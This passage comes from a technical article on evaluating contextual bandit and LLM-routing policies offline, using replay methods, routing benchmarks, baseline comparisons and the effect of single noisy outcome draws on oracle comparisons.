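We can use the six-event log above to evaluate the earlier learning policy, which tries A, B and C once each before settling on the option with the best average. The policy picks A first, so the evaluator discards event 1 (C) and keeps event 2 (A, 0.5). The policy then picks B, so the evaluator discards event 3 (C) and keeps event 4 (B, 0.9). Next the policy picks C, but the last two events are both A, so the log ends without a match. The policy has averaged 0.7 over two rounds, compared with 0.33 over six rounds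 on the full table. The 0.7 is accurate for those two rounds, but the policy hadn't finished trying each option.

The method works because the service chose at random, so the chance of a match is exactly 1/K whatever the context, the hidden rewards and the history so far. Discarding mismatches therefore doesn't favour any type of case, and the events that remain are distributed like new ones. Li and colleagues' first theorem shows that under rejection replay, as under full-table replay, every possible history of T rounds is as likely as in a live run, provided the log is long enough to supply T matches.

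Getting T matches takes KT events on average and, by the theorem, at most 2K(T + ln(1/δ)) events with probability at least 1 − δ. If the evaluator instead processes a log of fixed length L, the number of matches is random, with a mean of L/K. Li and colleagues warn that the average reward may then be biased.

Their second theorem covers fixed policies on such a log. If the policy's true average reward is g, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most a constant times

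√( (K · g / L) · ln(1/δ) )

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many events, and if the number of options doubles, it takes twice as many events to keep the error the same. For a fixed policy that doesn't randomise, rejection replay on a uniform log gives the same result as self-normalised weighting, because every match has weight K, which cancels and leaves the average of the matched rewards.

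Few services want to choose at random for long, since it means giving many users something worse. Li and colleagues concede that this may be too much to ask where mistakes have serious consequences. Rejection replay can also use a log with unequal propensities, but it must then discard some matches as well as the mismatches, and the smallest propensity determines how much of the log is usable. Suppose the logging policy picked an option 70% of the time in some contexts and 5% of the time in others. Keeping every match would overrepresent the first type of context, so the evaluator keeps only one in fourteen of those matches. Each event then has a 5% chance of being kept in either type of context, so a round uses twenty events on average, however few options there are.

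### Eleven options and 36,497 rows

RouterBench, which has 36,497 prompts and eleven models, illustrates the difference in precision. Suppose rewards are yes-or-no and a fixed router succeeds 60% of the time. We can evaluate it on the full table, or on a log of the same length in which a service sent each prompt to one of the eleven models at random.

| Data and method | Rounds or matches | Standard error |
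|---|---|---|
| Full table | 36,497 | 0.0026 |
| Log, rejection replay or self-normalised weighting | about 3,318 | 0.0085 |
| Log, doubly robust with every prediction set to 0.5 | about 3,318 | 0.0087 |
| Log, plain inverse propensity weighting | about 3,318 | 0.0131 |

The full table's standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 36,497). Rejection replay has the same variance per round but only an eleventh of the rounds, so its standard error is √11, or about 3.3, times as large. In plain inverse propensity weighting, each row contributes 11 if the router matches the log and succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The variance of one row's contribution is 11 × 0.6 − 0.6² = 6.24, compared with 0.24 in the full table. Inverse propensity weighting would therefore need 26 times as many rows, or about 949,000, to match the full table's precision.

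A router with a true success rate of 0.60 would usually score between 0.595 and 0.605 on the full table. With plain weighting on the log, it would usually score between 0.574 and 0.626, and many routers differ by less than the width of that range.

A better model of the rewards would narrow the gap. The doubly robust estimator would be as precise as the full table if the model predicted every outcome perfectly. A model that predicted only the router's average success rate, which is 60% on every kind of prompt, would give a standard error of 0.0085, barely lower than with a constant guess of 0.5.

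The comparison is less one-sided if we count model calls instead of prompts. Filling the table takes eleven calls per prompt, or 401,467 in total. A uniform log with that many calls, each on a new prompt, would also give about 36,497 matches, and so the same precision for this router. The table needs only an eleventh as many prompts to reach that precision.

### Why learning policies are harder to evaluate

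An evaluator can score each logged row separately for a fixed policy, but not for a learning policy, whose choices depend on the rewards it has received. *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2016) explains why the usual approach of training on 70% of the data and testing on the rest fails for learning policies. If the algorithm had run live, it would have chosen its own actions and so collected different training data.

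We could apply inverse propensity weighting to whole runs, but the weights soon become enormous. With eleven options and a uniform log, a particular sequence of ten choices has one chance in 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, of appearing. Our log contains 3,649 separate stretches of ten events, so the chance that any of them matches is about one in seven million. With K options and n logged events, Dudík and colleagues show the variance for runs of T rounds growing like T·Kᵀ/n. For rejection replay, the variance grows like KT/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Rejection replay can skip mismatches because the events are independent, so ten rounds take about 110 events.

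Even so, rejection replay shortens the run, because a log of T events gives the policy only about T/K rounds to learn. Nicol and colleagues call this "time acceleration". On our log, rejection replay would measure how a learning router does over its first 3,318 prompts rather than all 36,497.

Collecting more data is an easy remedy if the environment is stable, but often it isn't. News articles stay active for between a few hours and two days, and their click rates fall over time. If twenty articles are on offer, a policy in rejection replay gets only a twentieth as many visits before they disappear as it would get live. A longer log only adds other articles. Nicol and colleagues think this is the most likely reason a UCB-like algorithm, which learns quickly but ignores the context, won a competition that used rejection replay on Yahoo! data.

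Small errors can also accumulate, because a policy that learns from a slightly wrong mix of events will choose differently from then on. Dudík and colleagues bound the resulting bias in the total reward over T rounds by

(T(T + 1)/2) · ε/(1 − ε)

where ε measures how far the evaluator can distort the choice of events in any one round. With ε = 0.001 and 300 rounds, the bound is about 45, or 0.15 per round. This is a worst case, but it grows with the square of the number of rounds.

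### Getting longer runs from the same log

Nicol and colleagues resample the log so that each event appears K times on average, which lets rejection replay keep about as many events as the original log held. They repeat the process many times and average the results, whose spread indicates roughly how far to trust the average. In their simulations with ten articles, the method's error fell much faster than that of ordinary rejection replay as the log grew. They also cut the Yahoo! log into about 630 portions, each with a constant set of articles. On short stretches of this log, ordinary replay tended to underestimate UCB because UCB had too little time to learn.

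However, their theorems apply only to policies that have stopped changing. The evidence that the method works for a policy that is still learning comes from experiments.

*Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2012) uses the events that rejection replay throws away. Its evaluator computes a doubly robust estimate from every event, so a rejected event still contributes to the score even though the policy doesn't learn from it. The evaluator also accepts more events than the rule that keeps the sample unbiased would allow, and a setting q controls roughly how often it may break that rule.

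They tested this by masking a full table of 40,000 Reuters news articles with four possible categories. The policy was a classifier that kept learning for 300 rounds. They found its true average loss by ordinary full-table replay, running it 2,000 times on shuffled articles with all the labels available. The masked log favoured correct categories, and some propensities could be as low as about 1%. From about 32,000 events, rejection replay completed one run of 300 rounds but could not complete a run of 500.

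Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.018, compared with 0.033 for the direct method. With q at 1%, the new evaluator's error was only 0.009, because it could extract many more runs. But with q at 10%, its error rose to 0.095, almost all of it bias, making it the worst of the methods tested. The 2015 paper leaves open how to choose q in practice, and a partial log doesn't provide the true answer needed to tune it.

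The gain in usable data was just as large on the search engine's logs, where rejection replay kept about 900 of roughly 20,000 events and the new evaluator kept about 13,000. But the new evaluator helps less with policies that don't randomise. Dudík and colleagues give the example of a policy that cycles through the K options. On a uniform log, the evaluator still accepts only one event in K.

Mandel and colleagues also addressed environments where a choice affects what happens next, and logs that run out. One of their evaluators sorts the logged outcomes into queues, one for each combination of situation and option. When the algorithm picks an option, the evaluator returns the next outcome from the matching queue. No outcome is discarded because of a mismatch, and the evaluator doesn't require the propensities, which is useful when, for instance, doctors chose the treatments. The number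 of distinct situations must be manageable, so this evaluator can't handle contexts such as the text of a prompt.

Our six-event log has no contexts, so it has just three queues. A's holds 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, B's holds 0.9, and C's holds 0.2 and 0.5. The learning policy gets 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. It then picks B again, but B's queue is empty, so the run ends after three rounds, one more than with rejection replay.

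The run ended because the policy had found the best option, which appeared only once in the log. This is an example of a general bias. Mandel and colleagues describe a log in which the old policy chose one option 99% of the time, while the new algorithm chooses it half of the time. Runs in which the algorithm picks the common option are much more likely to have the data they need for the next step. The average reward at that step therefore comes mostly from those runs, even though every outcome was drawn from the right distribution.

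To remove this bias, they developed a version that accepts or rejects whole episodes, each with the same acceptance probability. Whether the data run out then no longer depends on what the algorithm did. With a further correction for runs that end early, the estimates are unbiased even with finite data, which they describe as a first. Rejection replay on a uniform log already has a constant acceptance probability, 1/K. However, on data from 11,550 players of an educational game about fractions, the constant-probability version typically accepted hardly any episodes unless they were very short.

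### Using past A/B tests to plan an adaptive experiment

Old A/B tests make good partial logs because the company assigned the options at random with known probabilities. Many companies have them, though most have neither a full table nor a uniform log over many options. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) use such tests to decide whether to replace a fixed test with a bandit that adapts to each user.

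Their procedure fits reward models on one part of the old test, then uses the doubly robust estimator on the rest to compare several bandit policies with simple rules, such as always choosing the same option. If the bandit policies perform clearly better, users probably differ in ways worth adapting to.

The procedure was first tried in simulated tests with 3,000 users and two options. One test had three types of user. The first option succeeded 80% of the time with one type and 10% with another, the second option did the reverse, and both succeeded half of the time with the third type. The procedure favoured the bandit policies. In follow-up simulations of 500 rounds, these policies earned between 346 and 352 on average, compared with about 234 for always choosing the same option. In another test, where all users were alike and the options succeeded 60% and 55% of the time, the bandit policies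 did no better than always choosing the better option.

The results on three public datasets were mixed. In Hillstrom, an email marketing test with 64,000 customers, the uncertainty ranges of the best bandit policies and the best simple rules overlapped heavily, so the case for adapting was weak. In 2.5 million rows from the advertising company Criteo, the bandit policies consistently performed better. In LaLonde, a job training dataset with only 614 people, no policy was clearly best, which Alves and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of comparable people in the two groups.

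An important limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the procedure scores each policy as a fixed rule, in the state it reached after training on the old test, and so leaves out what the policy would do while learning. The follow-up simulations also started from trained policies and used the same reward probabilities that had generated the training data. A strong result like Criteo's is therefore good evidence for treating users differently, but weaker evidence for using a bandit, since the company could deploy the trained rule without updating it.

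Rejection replay on the same data would test the learning itself. Hillstrom assigned its three options equally, so its 64,000 events would give a learning policy about 21,000 rounds. Criteo's test put 84.6% of users in one group and 15.4% in the other. Discarding enough events to correct for that imbalance would still leave about 385,000 rounds.

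## What do the datasets used for replay actually test?

A replayed score can be accurate and still reveal little about how well a policy learns online. On some datasets, a policy that never explores deliberately does almost as well as one designed to explore. On others, a fixed rule such as "send coding questions to this model" earns most of the reward that good policies earn. Before we attribute a policy's score to skill at online learning, we need to know how well a policy without that skill can score on the same dataset.

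### The contextual bandit bake-off

In 2018, Bietti and colleagues compared several exploration methods on their collection of more than 500 converted datasets. The simplest, Greedy, always picks the option with the lowest predicted loss. ε-greedy does the same but picks at random in a small share of rounds. Greedy bagging trains several models on randomly reweighted versions of the data and picks each option in proportion to how many models choose it. Cover-NU also trains several models, but encourages the later ones to choose different options from the earlier ones. RegCB estimates a range of plausible losses for each option and picks the one with the lowest plausible loss, so it tries options that might turn out to be good.

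To compare two policies on a dataset, they replayed both and tested whether their average losses differed significantly at the 5% level. A policy's lead over another is the number of datasets where it did significantly better minus the number where it did significantly worse. They preferred these counts to an overall average because the policies' relative performance varied so much between datasets. The table covers 330 datasets that they hadn't used to choose any of the policies' settings except the learning rate, which they tuned on every dataset.

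| Opponent | RegCB's lead | Greedy's lead |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB | | −7 |
| Greedy | +7 | |
| Cover-NU | +26 | +10 |
| Greedy bagging | +49 | +50 |
| ε-greedy | +68 | +54 |

RegCB did best overall, but its lead over Greedy was only 7 across 330 datasets. Both did much better than ε-greedy, which suggests that random exploration usually hurt performance more than it helped.

However, Greedy's second place depended partly on how the researchers coded the losses. In these runs, a right choice had a loss of −1 and a wrong choice a loss of 0. When they used 0 for a right choice and 1 for a wrong one, RegCB's lead over Greedy grew to 64, and Cover-NU overtook Greedy by 17. The two codings describe the same problem, but if a model starts by predicting a loss of 0 for every choice, it is predicting that every choice is wrong under the first coding and right under the second. Bietti and colleagues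 suggest that the first is usually the better starting guess, because a learner is often wrong early on.

Bandit feedback was also unusually informative on many of the datasets. Of the 525 multiclass datasets, 404 have only two options, exactly one of which is right, so seeing one option's loss reveals the other's. A policy could therefore learn as much from bandit feedback as from full feedback on these datasets. Greedy didn't use this information, since it updated its prediction only for the option it chose. Only 89 of the 330 datasets in the table have three or more options. On those, Greedy fell narrowly to third, behind RegCB by 5 and Cover-NU by 6.

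Most of the streams were also short, with 1,000 rows or fewer in 364 of the 525 datasets. But Greedy also did well on the 43 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, where it trailed RegCB by only 3 and led Cover-NU by 16.

Two search-ranking datasets show how little exploration can matter. On the Microsoft dataset, an ordinary online learner with full feedback had an average loss of 0.789. With bandit feedback, RegCB's loss was 0.790, Greedy's 0.791 and ε-greedy's 0.806. On the Yahoo! dataset, the full-feedback learner and RegCB both had a loss of 0.588, and Greedy's was 0.589. Hiding the other options' losses did almost no harm to RegCB or Greedy, probably because the models used the same set of features and the same weights for every document, so trying one document also gave information about the others.

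### How a greedy policy can explore by accident

A greedy policy does not explore on purpose, but it may still try uncertain options if its contexts vary enough. For example, suppose a router chooses between models A and B for two kinds of prompt, coding (x = +1) and chat (x = −1). Each model's average reward is 0.5 + θx, where θ is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. A therefore averages 0.6 on coding and 0.4 on chat, while B averages 0.9 and 0.1. The router uses the correct formula but has to estimate θ separately for each model.

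The router tries each model once on a coding prompt. A earns its usual 0.6, but B happens to earn only 0.2, so the router estimates B's θ as −0.3. After that, every reward equals its average.

| Prompt | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Router picks | Reward | New estimate of B's θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.40 | 0.80 | B | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 0.60 | 0.55 | A | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chat | 0.40 | 0.45 | B | 0.1 | 0.17 |
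| Coding | 0.60 | 0.67 | B | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Chat | 0.40 | 0.28 | A | 0.4 | 0.23 |

The same error makes the router underestimate B at coding and overestimate it at chat. The router therefore sends chat prompts to B, and B's poor results correct the estimate. By the fourth prompt, the router chooses the right model for both kinds of prompt.

If every prompt had been about coding, the router would have compared 0.6 for A with 0.2 for B and never picked B again. It would have lost 0.3 per prompt, or 3,000 over 10,000 prompts.

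Bietti and colleagues cite theoretical work that generalizes the successful case. If the contexts are diverse enough and some other assumptions hold, every option keeps a non-zero chance of being chosen in each round, and the greedy policy's regret can be bounded. They also suggest that noise from online training and random tie-breaking may have added some exploration.

Diversity alone isn't enough, though. The router in the example recovered because it used results on chat prompts to update its estimates for coding prompts. If it had kept a separate average for each model on each kind of prompt, B's poor results on chat wouldn't have changed its estimate of B on coding, and it would have avoided B on coding prompts forever. A router that relies mainly on task labels could have the same problem.

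Even where a greedy policy earns more, exploration has a benefit that average loss doesn't measure, because it produces a log that can be used to evaluate other policies. Bietti and colleagues used each policy's log to estimate the loss of choosing at random, which is exactly 1 − 1/K on a multiclass dataset with K classes. The estimates from ε-greedy's logs were good, but those from Greedy, RegCB and Cover-NU were poor because these policies concentrated on a few promising options. A service that plans to test new policies on its old logs might therefore prefer a policy that scored worse in the bake-off.

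### What converting a dataset builds in

A converted classification dataset usually has only one right option per row, so a correct choice also reveals that all the others were wrong. A policy that is right 90% of the time could therefore learn from every option's reward in 90% of rounds, however many options there are. A click on a news headline reveals less, because the visitor might also have clicked on the others.

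Shuffling the rows also removes trends and long runs of similar cases. Bietti and colleagues call the lack of drift a key limitation of their study, and say that suitable public data with drift weren't readily available. Without drift, a policy that has found a good rule can safely stop exploring. This especially helps greedy policies, because in a live system an option that was bad in January might be the best one by March, and a greedy policy might never try it again.

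The rewards are also noise-free, in that picking the same option on the same row always gives the same reward, whereas a real visitor might click on a headline one day and ignore it the next. The rewards can still look random to the policy, because the features don't always determine the label. On 324 of the 525 datasets, even the online learner with full feedback was wrong more than 20% of the time.

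Finally, people usually publish classification datasets because the features help predict the label, so a policy replayed on them starts with contexts already known to be useful. In a live service, deciding what to put in the context may be much of the work.

These features make converted datasets a reasonable test of how efficiently a policy learns to predict from partial feedback, but a weaker test of exploration, especially when there are only two options.

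### A router without its most important baseline

Model routing data avoids some of these limitations, because several models may answer a prompt correctly, or none may, and the rewards usually include cost. But routing tables pool questions from a few benchmarks, which makes part of the problem easy.

In Tsai and Tran's 20-slice replay of RouterBench, the reward is

r = q · exp(−λc̃)

where q is the answer's quality, c̃ is its cost on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the cost penalty. (The paper doesn't give λ's value.) They trained a neural network to predict this reward and used an algorithm called NeuralUCB, which adds a bonus to models whose rewards are uncertain. A second part of the network decides when to apply the bonus.

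| Policy | Average reward per slice |
|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Always the cheapest | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| RouteLLM-BERT | 0.35 to 0.36 |
| Random | 0.31 to 0.33 |

NeuralUCB clearly beat all three baselines, but none of them always used the model with the highest average reward. Tsai and Tran must have ranked the models by average reward, because they gave RouteLLM-BERT, a router that chooses between two models, the ones with the highest and lowest averages. They don't report the highest average, though. If it was close to 0.60, NeuralUCB may have learned little more than which model to use for everything.

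NeuralUCB's average also stayed nearly flat after the first slice, which the paper leaves out of its formal comparison because of how the policy started. This suggests that the router learned most of what it would learn within a few thousand prompts, since it would probably have kept improving if it had kept finding finer differences between them. The router may not have needed much detail from the text, because it also had a label for each prompt's domain, and changing the text encoder, which turns prompts into numbers, made little difference except for one encoder that did worse.

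Tsai and Tran report that NeuralUCB spent about 33% as much as a reference that always took the highest-quality choice. They also note that for many prompts, the highest-quality choice gave the highest reward, which limits what any router could gain.

### Learning from a masked table

Another approach is to hide most of a full table during training, then test the finished router on other prompts. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained a policy called BaRP this way. During training, the policy takes a prompt and a pair of weights for quality and cost, samples a model, and receives only that model's result. Operators can change the quality and cost weights without retraining.

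However, BaRP made 100 passes over its training data, while a live router usually receives each prompt once. After 100 passes, a policy that chose uniformly among eleven models would have tried all eleven on more than 99.9% of the prompts. BaRP's choices became less uniform as it learned, so it probably tried fewer models per prompt, but it could still compare several on the same prompt. It also stopped learning before the test, so its score measures a fixed policy trained on partly hidden data rather than performance during online learning.

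Across five familiar tasks, BaRP averaged 73.6%, and always using the largest model averaged 70.9%. Almost all of this gain came from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, where BaRP scored 43.0% and the largest model 29.2%. Natural Questions isn't part of RouterBench, and it was tested with a different set of models. The paper doesn't list each model's score on it, so always using some other single model might have produced the same gain.

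On the other four tasks, which come from RouterBench, the published scores allow a fuller comparison.

| Policy | Average score on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4 | 81.3% |
| BaRP | 81.2% |
| Best single model for each task | 81.4% |

The last row is a lookup that uses Claude v2 for grade-school mathematics and GPT-4 for everything else. Even perfect knowledge of the task adds only 0.1 percentage points, so comparing quality alone barely tests routing here. BaRP's advantage was mainly its cost, which was about a seventh of that of the largest models, averaged over all eight tasks in the study.

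Wei and colleagues also compared BaRP's training method with three standard bandit algorithms. BaRP scored 0.743, compared with 0.656 for ε-greedy, 0.643 for LinTS and 0.617 for LinUCB, but it chose more expensive models. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the bandit algorithms' linear models. However, BaRP still scored 0.740 when they gave it a linear final layer, so something else probably explains most of the difference.

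### How much does bandit feedback cost?

Running the same algorithm with full feedback can isolate the effect of bandit feedback, and Sridhar and colleagues did this in their July 2026 comparison on three routing tables. Their method, CABS-D, combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with one that also receives predicted rewards for some of the models it didn't call. The table below gives average reward when cost had a low weight.

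| Method | Open LLM Leaderboard | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.587 |
| ε-greedy | 0.454 | 0.606 | 0.719 |
| LinUCB | 0.488 | 0.628 | 0.758 |
| LinTS | 0.502 | 0.651 | 0.763 |
| CARROT (trained beforehand) | 0.512 | 0.646 | 0.762 |
| CABS-D (linear) | 0.533 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| LinUCB with full feedback | 0.563 | 0.684 | 0.796 |

With bandit feedback, LinUCB achieved 58% to 82% of the improvement over random choice that it did with full feedback. On RouterBench, CABS-D closed about 85% of the remaining gap. But CABS-D predicts rewards with a network trained on earlier data, so its lead over LinUCB comes from both better use of feedback and information from before the stream.

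On RouterBench, roughly four-fifths of LinUCB's regret remained with full feedback. The reported rewards and regrets imply that the comparator's average reward was about 0.889 per prompt, so LinUCB's regret against it was about 0.26 with bandit feedback and 0.21 with full feedback. The remaining regret came from the difficulty of predicting which model would do best, and probably also from lucky answers that raised the comparator's score, rather than from hidden rewards.

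In theory, bandit feedback can lead to much higher regret. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) derives regret bounds for routing among K models that are larger by a factor of √K under bandit feedback than under full feedback, or about 3.3 for eleven models. But these are upper bounds on regret against the best predictable choice, whereas much of the regret on RouterBench may be unavoidable.

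An algorithm's full-feedback result is an upper bound only for that algorithm. On RouterBench, the linear version of CABS-D earned 0.675, more than the 0.670 NeuralUCB earned with full feedback, perhaps because CABS-D's simpler model suited the data better.

CARROT, a router trained beforehand and not updated during the stream, also beat LinUCB on all three tables. When the reward gave more weight to cost, LinUCB beat CARROT on RouterBench and SPROUT. Whether online learning is worthwhile can therefore depend on the reward as well as the data.

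These newer comparisons don't settle which exploration method is best either. On all three of Sridhar and colleagues' tables, LinTS beat LinUCB, which beat ε-greedy. In the BaRP study, ε-greedy had the highest average score of the three and LinUCB the lowest. Neither main comparison includes a purely greedy policy, so neither tests whether the bake-off's most surprising result holds on routing data.

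### Recognising the task may be most of the job

LLMRouterBench, published in January 2026, helps explain why many routing methods get similar scores. It records nearly 400,000 outcomes from two pools of models and 21 datasets. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained each router on 70% of the prompts, tested it on the remaining 30%, and repeated this with five random splits. The routers had full feedback in training and didn't learn during the test, so the benchmark measures how well they predict.

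On the pool of small models, four leading methods were nearly tied. One of them, Avengers, just groups prompts into 64 clusters of similar text and routes by cluster, without training a neural network. Replacing the text encoder with much weaker ones made no significant difference. The leading methods also scored close to a "Dataset Oracle", which sends every prompt in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the gain from routing may come from broad distinctions such as mathematics versus code.

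Their published scores show how broad those distinctions are. The best single small model, Qwen3-8B, averages 69.2% over fifteen datasets. Using the best model for each dataset raises the average to 73.2%. Most of that improvement comes from MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python exercises on which a model specialised for coding does much better. A router that sent those two datasets to the coding model and everything else to Qwen3-8B would average 71.7%, which is more than 60% of the improvement.

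The flagship models show a similar pattern. GPT-5 has the highest average, and the best routers improved on it by up to 4%. A lookup table that assigns one model to each of the ten datasets would improve on it by 4.9%, though the table has some advantage because the same results are used to choose its models and score them. Several routers did worse than GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router, which used its own pool of models, scored 24.7% lower.

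Better routing could still improve accuracy in principle. For 410 test prompts, at most three of the twenty small models answered correctly. On these prompts, Avengers picked a model that answered correctly 24.6% of the time and EmbedLLM, another leading method, 23.2%, compared with at most 15% for a random choice. Some of these correct answers may have been luck, but a router that could identify the models that are reliably good at such prompts would be much more accurate on them.

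Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, measured the role of task type more directly, partly in response to the "routing plateau", an earlier finding that 21 routing methods achieved nearly the same results. Lee gave fourteen models 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, covering seven task types such as mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents. Every model answered every question twice, and Lee counted a question as correct only if both answers were right.

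| Rule | Questions right out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Any model right | 274 |

The best single model got 29 questions wrong that at least one other model could answer. Choosing one model per task type gained 21 of them, or 72%. Seven of the remaining eight were about coding. On the first run alone, choosing by task type gained 19 of 31 such questions, or 61%.

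Lee chose the best model for each task type using the same 294 questions that measured the result, and warns about this in the abstract. This could inflate the result considerably, because each task type has only 42 questions. If all fourteen models had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of each other, picking the highest-scoring model for each task type would still beat the best single model by about 17 questions on average, by luck alone.

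Real models' mistakes overlap much more than that. If the mistakes were independent, at least one of the fourteen models would almost certainly get each question right, but all fourteen failed on 20 questions. This overlap reduces the gains that luck can produce, so some of the 21-question improvement is probably real, but we can't tell from the study how much. The larger datasets in LLMRouterBench provide better evidence. On MBPP's 974 exercises, the coding model beat Qwen3-8B by 21 percentage points, far more than luck could explain.

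Each of Lee's task types also came from a single source, so a router could succeed by recognising the source's format instead of the skill a question requires. Any benchmark that pools a few datasets has the same problem. MBPP exercises, for example, share a similar format, so a simple clustering method may be able to separate them from everything else. Real users write messier prompts. Someone might paste in a spreadsheet, ask for a formula and then want the result explained, which doesn't fit neatly into any benchmark category.

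### Baselines that show what a policy learned

When the tasks in a table are easy to tell apart, a learning policy mainly has to learn each model's average performance on each task. RouterBench has eight datasets and eleven models, so there are 88 averages to learn. Trying every model 50 times on every dataset would take 4,400 prompts, or 12% of the stream. The policy could then do well on the rest without exploring or learning any more. Its high score would be accurate for this data, but the same policy might do much worse on traffic with no obvious categories.

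An evaluator can find out what a policy learned by adding baselines that each remove one possible explanation for its score.

| Baseline | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Random choice or the cheapest option | The policy found something better than a crude rule |
| Best fixed option | It benefited from changing its choice between cases |
| Best option for each task type, chosen on separate rows | It found useful differences within task types |
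| A separate bandit for each task type, which never sees the text | It learned more than a lookup from the same feedback |
| The same policy without deliberate exploration | Exploration earned more than it cost |

The first two lookups in this table, the best fixed option and the best option per task type, lose no reward to exploration. A good learning policy may therefore score below them on a short stream, and the evaluator should check whether it catches up. The separate bandits are a fairer comparison because they also start with no knowledge and see only the rewards of the models they choose.

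A stricter test is to replay one task type at a time. If every prompt is a coding question, recognising the task type doesn't help, so the policy has to find differences between individual prompts to beat the best fixed model.

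## What goes wrong when each outcome was recorded only once?

Most fully logged tables hold one outcome per cell (a pairing of a row and an option). But many outcomes would vary if they were recorded again, so their cells hold just one draw from a range of possible outcomes. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A person who watched a video to the end on Monday might have skipped it on Friday.

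Lee ran 14 models twice on 294 questions, using settings meant to make the answers repeatable. Even so, 221 of the 4,116 results (5.4%) changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In the first run, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first with 249 correct answers each. In the second, Opus got 252 and Fable 244. The hindsight oracle's lead over the best single model fell from 31 questions to 25.

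This randomness inflates the hindsight oracle's score and can mislead evaluators who use the same rows repeatedly. It doesn't bias the score of a policy that processes each row only once, as the earlier proof showed.

### Why one draw is enough to score a policy

Suppose model m answers prompt i correctly with probability pᵢₘ. A router that chooses m before seeing any response has an expected reward of pᵢₘ both live and in replay. Any single recorded result may be lucky or unlucky, but the luck averages out over many prompts.

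One draw per cell also gives a learning policy realistic feedback, since a live policy would receive one noisy result per round. If an evaluator recorded ten responses per cell and revealed their average, the policy would get more precise feedback than in live use and would probably learn faster. The evaluator can use averages to score the policy's choices, but should reveal only one draw at a time to the policy.

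### Why no policy can match the hindsight oracle

Suppose two models, A and B, each independently answer a prompt correctly half the time. There are four equally likely results.

| A | B | Always A | Always B | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

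A router that must choose one option before any outcome is drawn scores 0.5 on average, even if it knows both success rates exactly. This is the single-commit ceiling, the best expected score possible under that constraint. The oracle averages 0.75 because it sees both results first and picks a correct one if there is one.

Even a perfect router has an average regret of 0.25 per round against the oracle, or 2,500 over 10,000 prompts like this one. Learning cannot reduce this regret, so an evaluator who saw it grow linearly might wrongly conclude that the router had failed to learn.

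Luck affects the best fixed option much less, because its average covers the whole stream. Over 10,000 of these prompts, the luckier of the two models would average about 0.503, which is 0.003 above its true success rate.

Comparators like the oracle are older than language models. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for choosing between algorithms, compares each selection method with a "virtual best solver" that uses the best algorithm for each problem. If each algorithm always takes the same time on a given problem, a perfect selector could match the virtual best solver. If running times vary at random, the virtual best solver has the same flaw as the oracle.

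### How replay can reuse the same luck

Suppose the prompt from the example appears twice in a stream, and a learning policy picks A the first time. If A was right, the policy picks A again and is certain to be right, because the table holds the same result. If A was wrong, the policy switches to B, which has a 50% chance of being right. The policy's expected reward the second time is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In a live service, the models would generate a new answer each time, and the expected reward would be 0.5.

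This happens even if live users repeat prompts as often as the stream does. The evaluator can prevent it by recording several draws per cell and using a new one at each visit.

A policy's score also benefits from luck if its settings were chosen on the same draws. Suppose we test 20 versions of a router on 1,000 prompts, and all of them have a true success rate of 60%. If their scores vary independently, the highest-scoring version will score about 63%. Versions of one router usually agree on many prompts, which makes the effect smaller. Replaying the same rows in a new order doesn't remove this advantage, but scoring the chosen version on new rows does.

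Reshuffling the prompts averages out the effect of their order, but not the randomness in the recorded outcomes. A router that always picks A gets the same score in every shuffle, so an error bar calculated across shuffles would be zero. With 1,000 prompts and a true success rate of 50%, that score would still typically be off by 1.6 percentage points.

### Separating better choices from extra attempts

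Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives a general version of the two-model example. For each prompt i, Chen defines three quantities:

- the single-commit ceiling, Rᵢ = maxₘ pᵢₘ
- the union, Uᵢ = 1 − ∏ₘ (1 − pᵢₘ), which is the probability that at least one model is right if their results are independent
- the premium, Δᵢ = Uᵢ − Rᵢ

In the example, the ceiling is 0.5, the union is 0.75 and the premium is 0.25. The premium is the probability that the best model fails and at least one other succeeds, so it is zero if one model always succeeds or if only one model ever does. It is large if many models succeed occasionally. If ten models each succeed 10% of the time, independently of one another, the ceiling is 0.10 and the union is 0.65, so the premium is 0.55.

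To calculate the union from the success rates, we also need to know how the models' results are related. The union is 0.5 if A and B always succeed or fail together, and 1 if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Chen proves that the possible values of the union are exactly those from Rᵢ to the smaller of 1 and Σₘ pᵢₘ.

Different models' responses to the same prompt can usually be reasonably treated as independent when each comes from a separate call with its own random numbers. Models tend to fail on the same hard prompts, but their success rates on those prompts already reflect this. In Chen's data, the share of prompts that at least one model answered correctly in the same numbered draw was within 0.3 percentage points of the share expected under independence.

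If q is a router's average score, and U, R and Δ are the averages over all prompts, then

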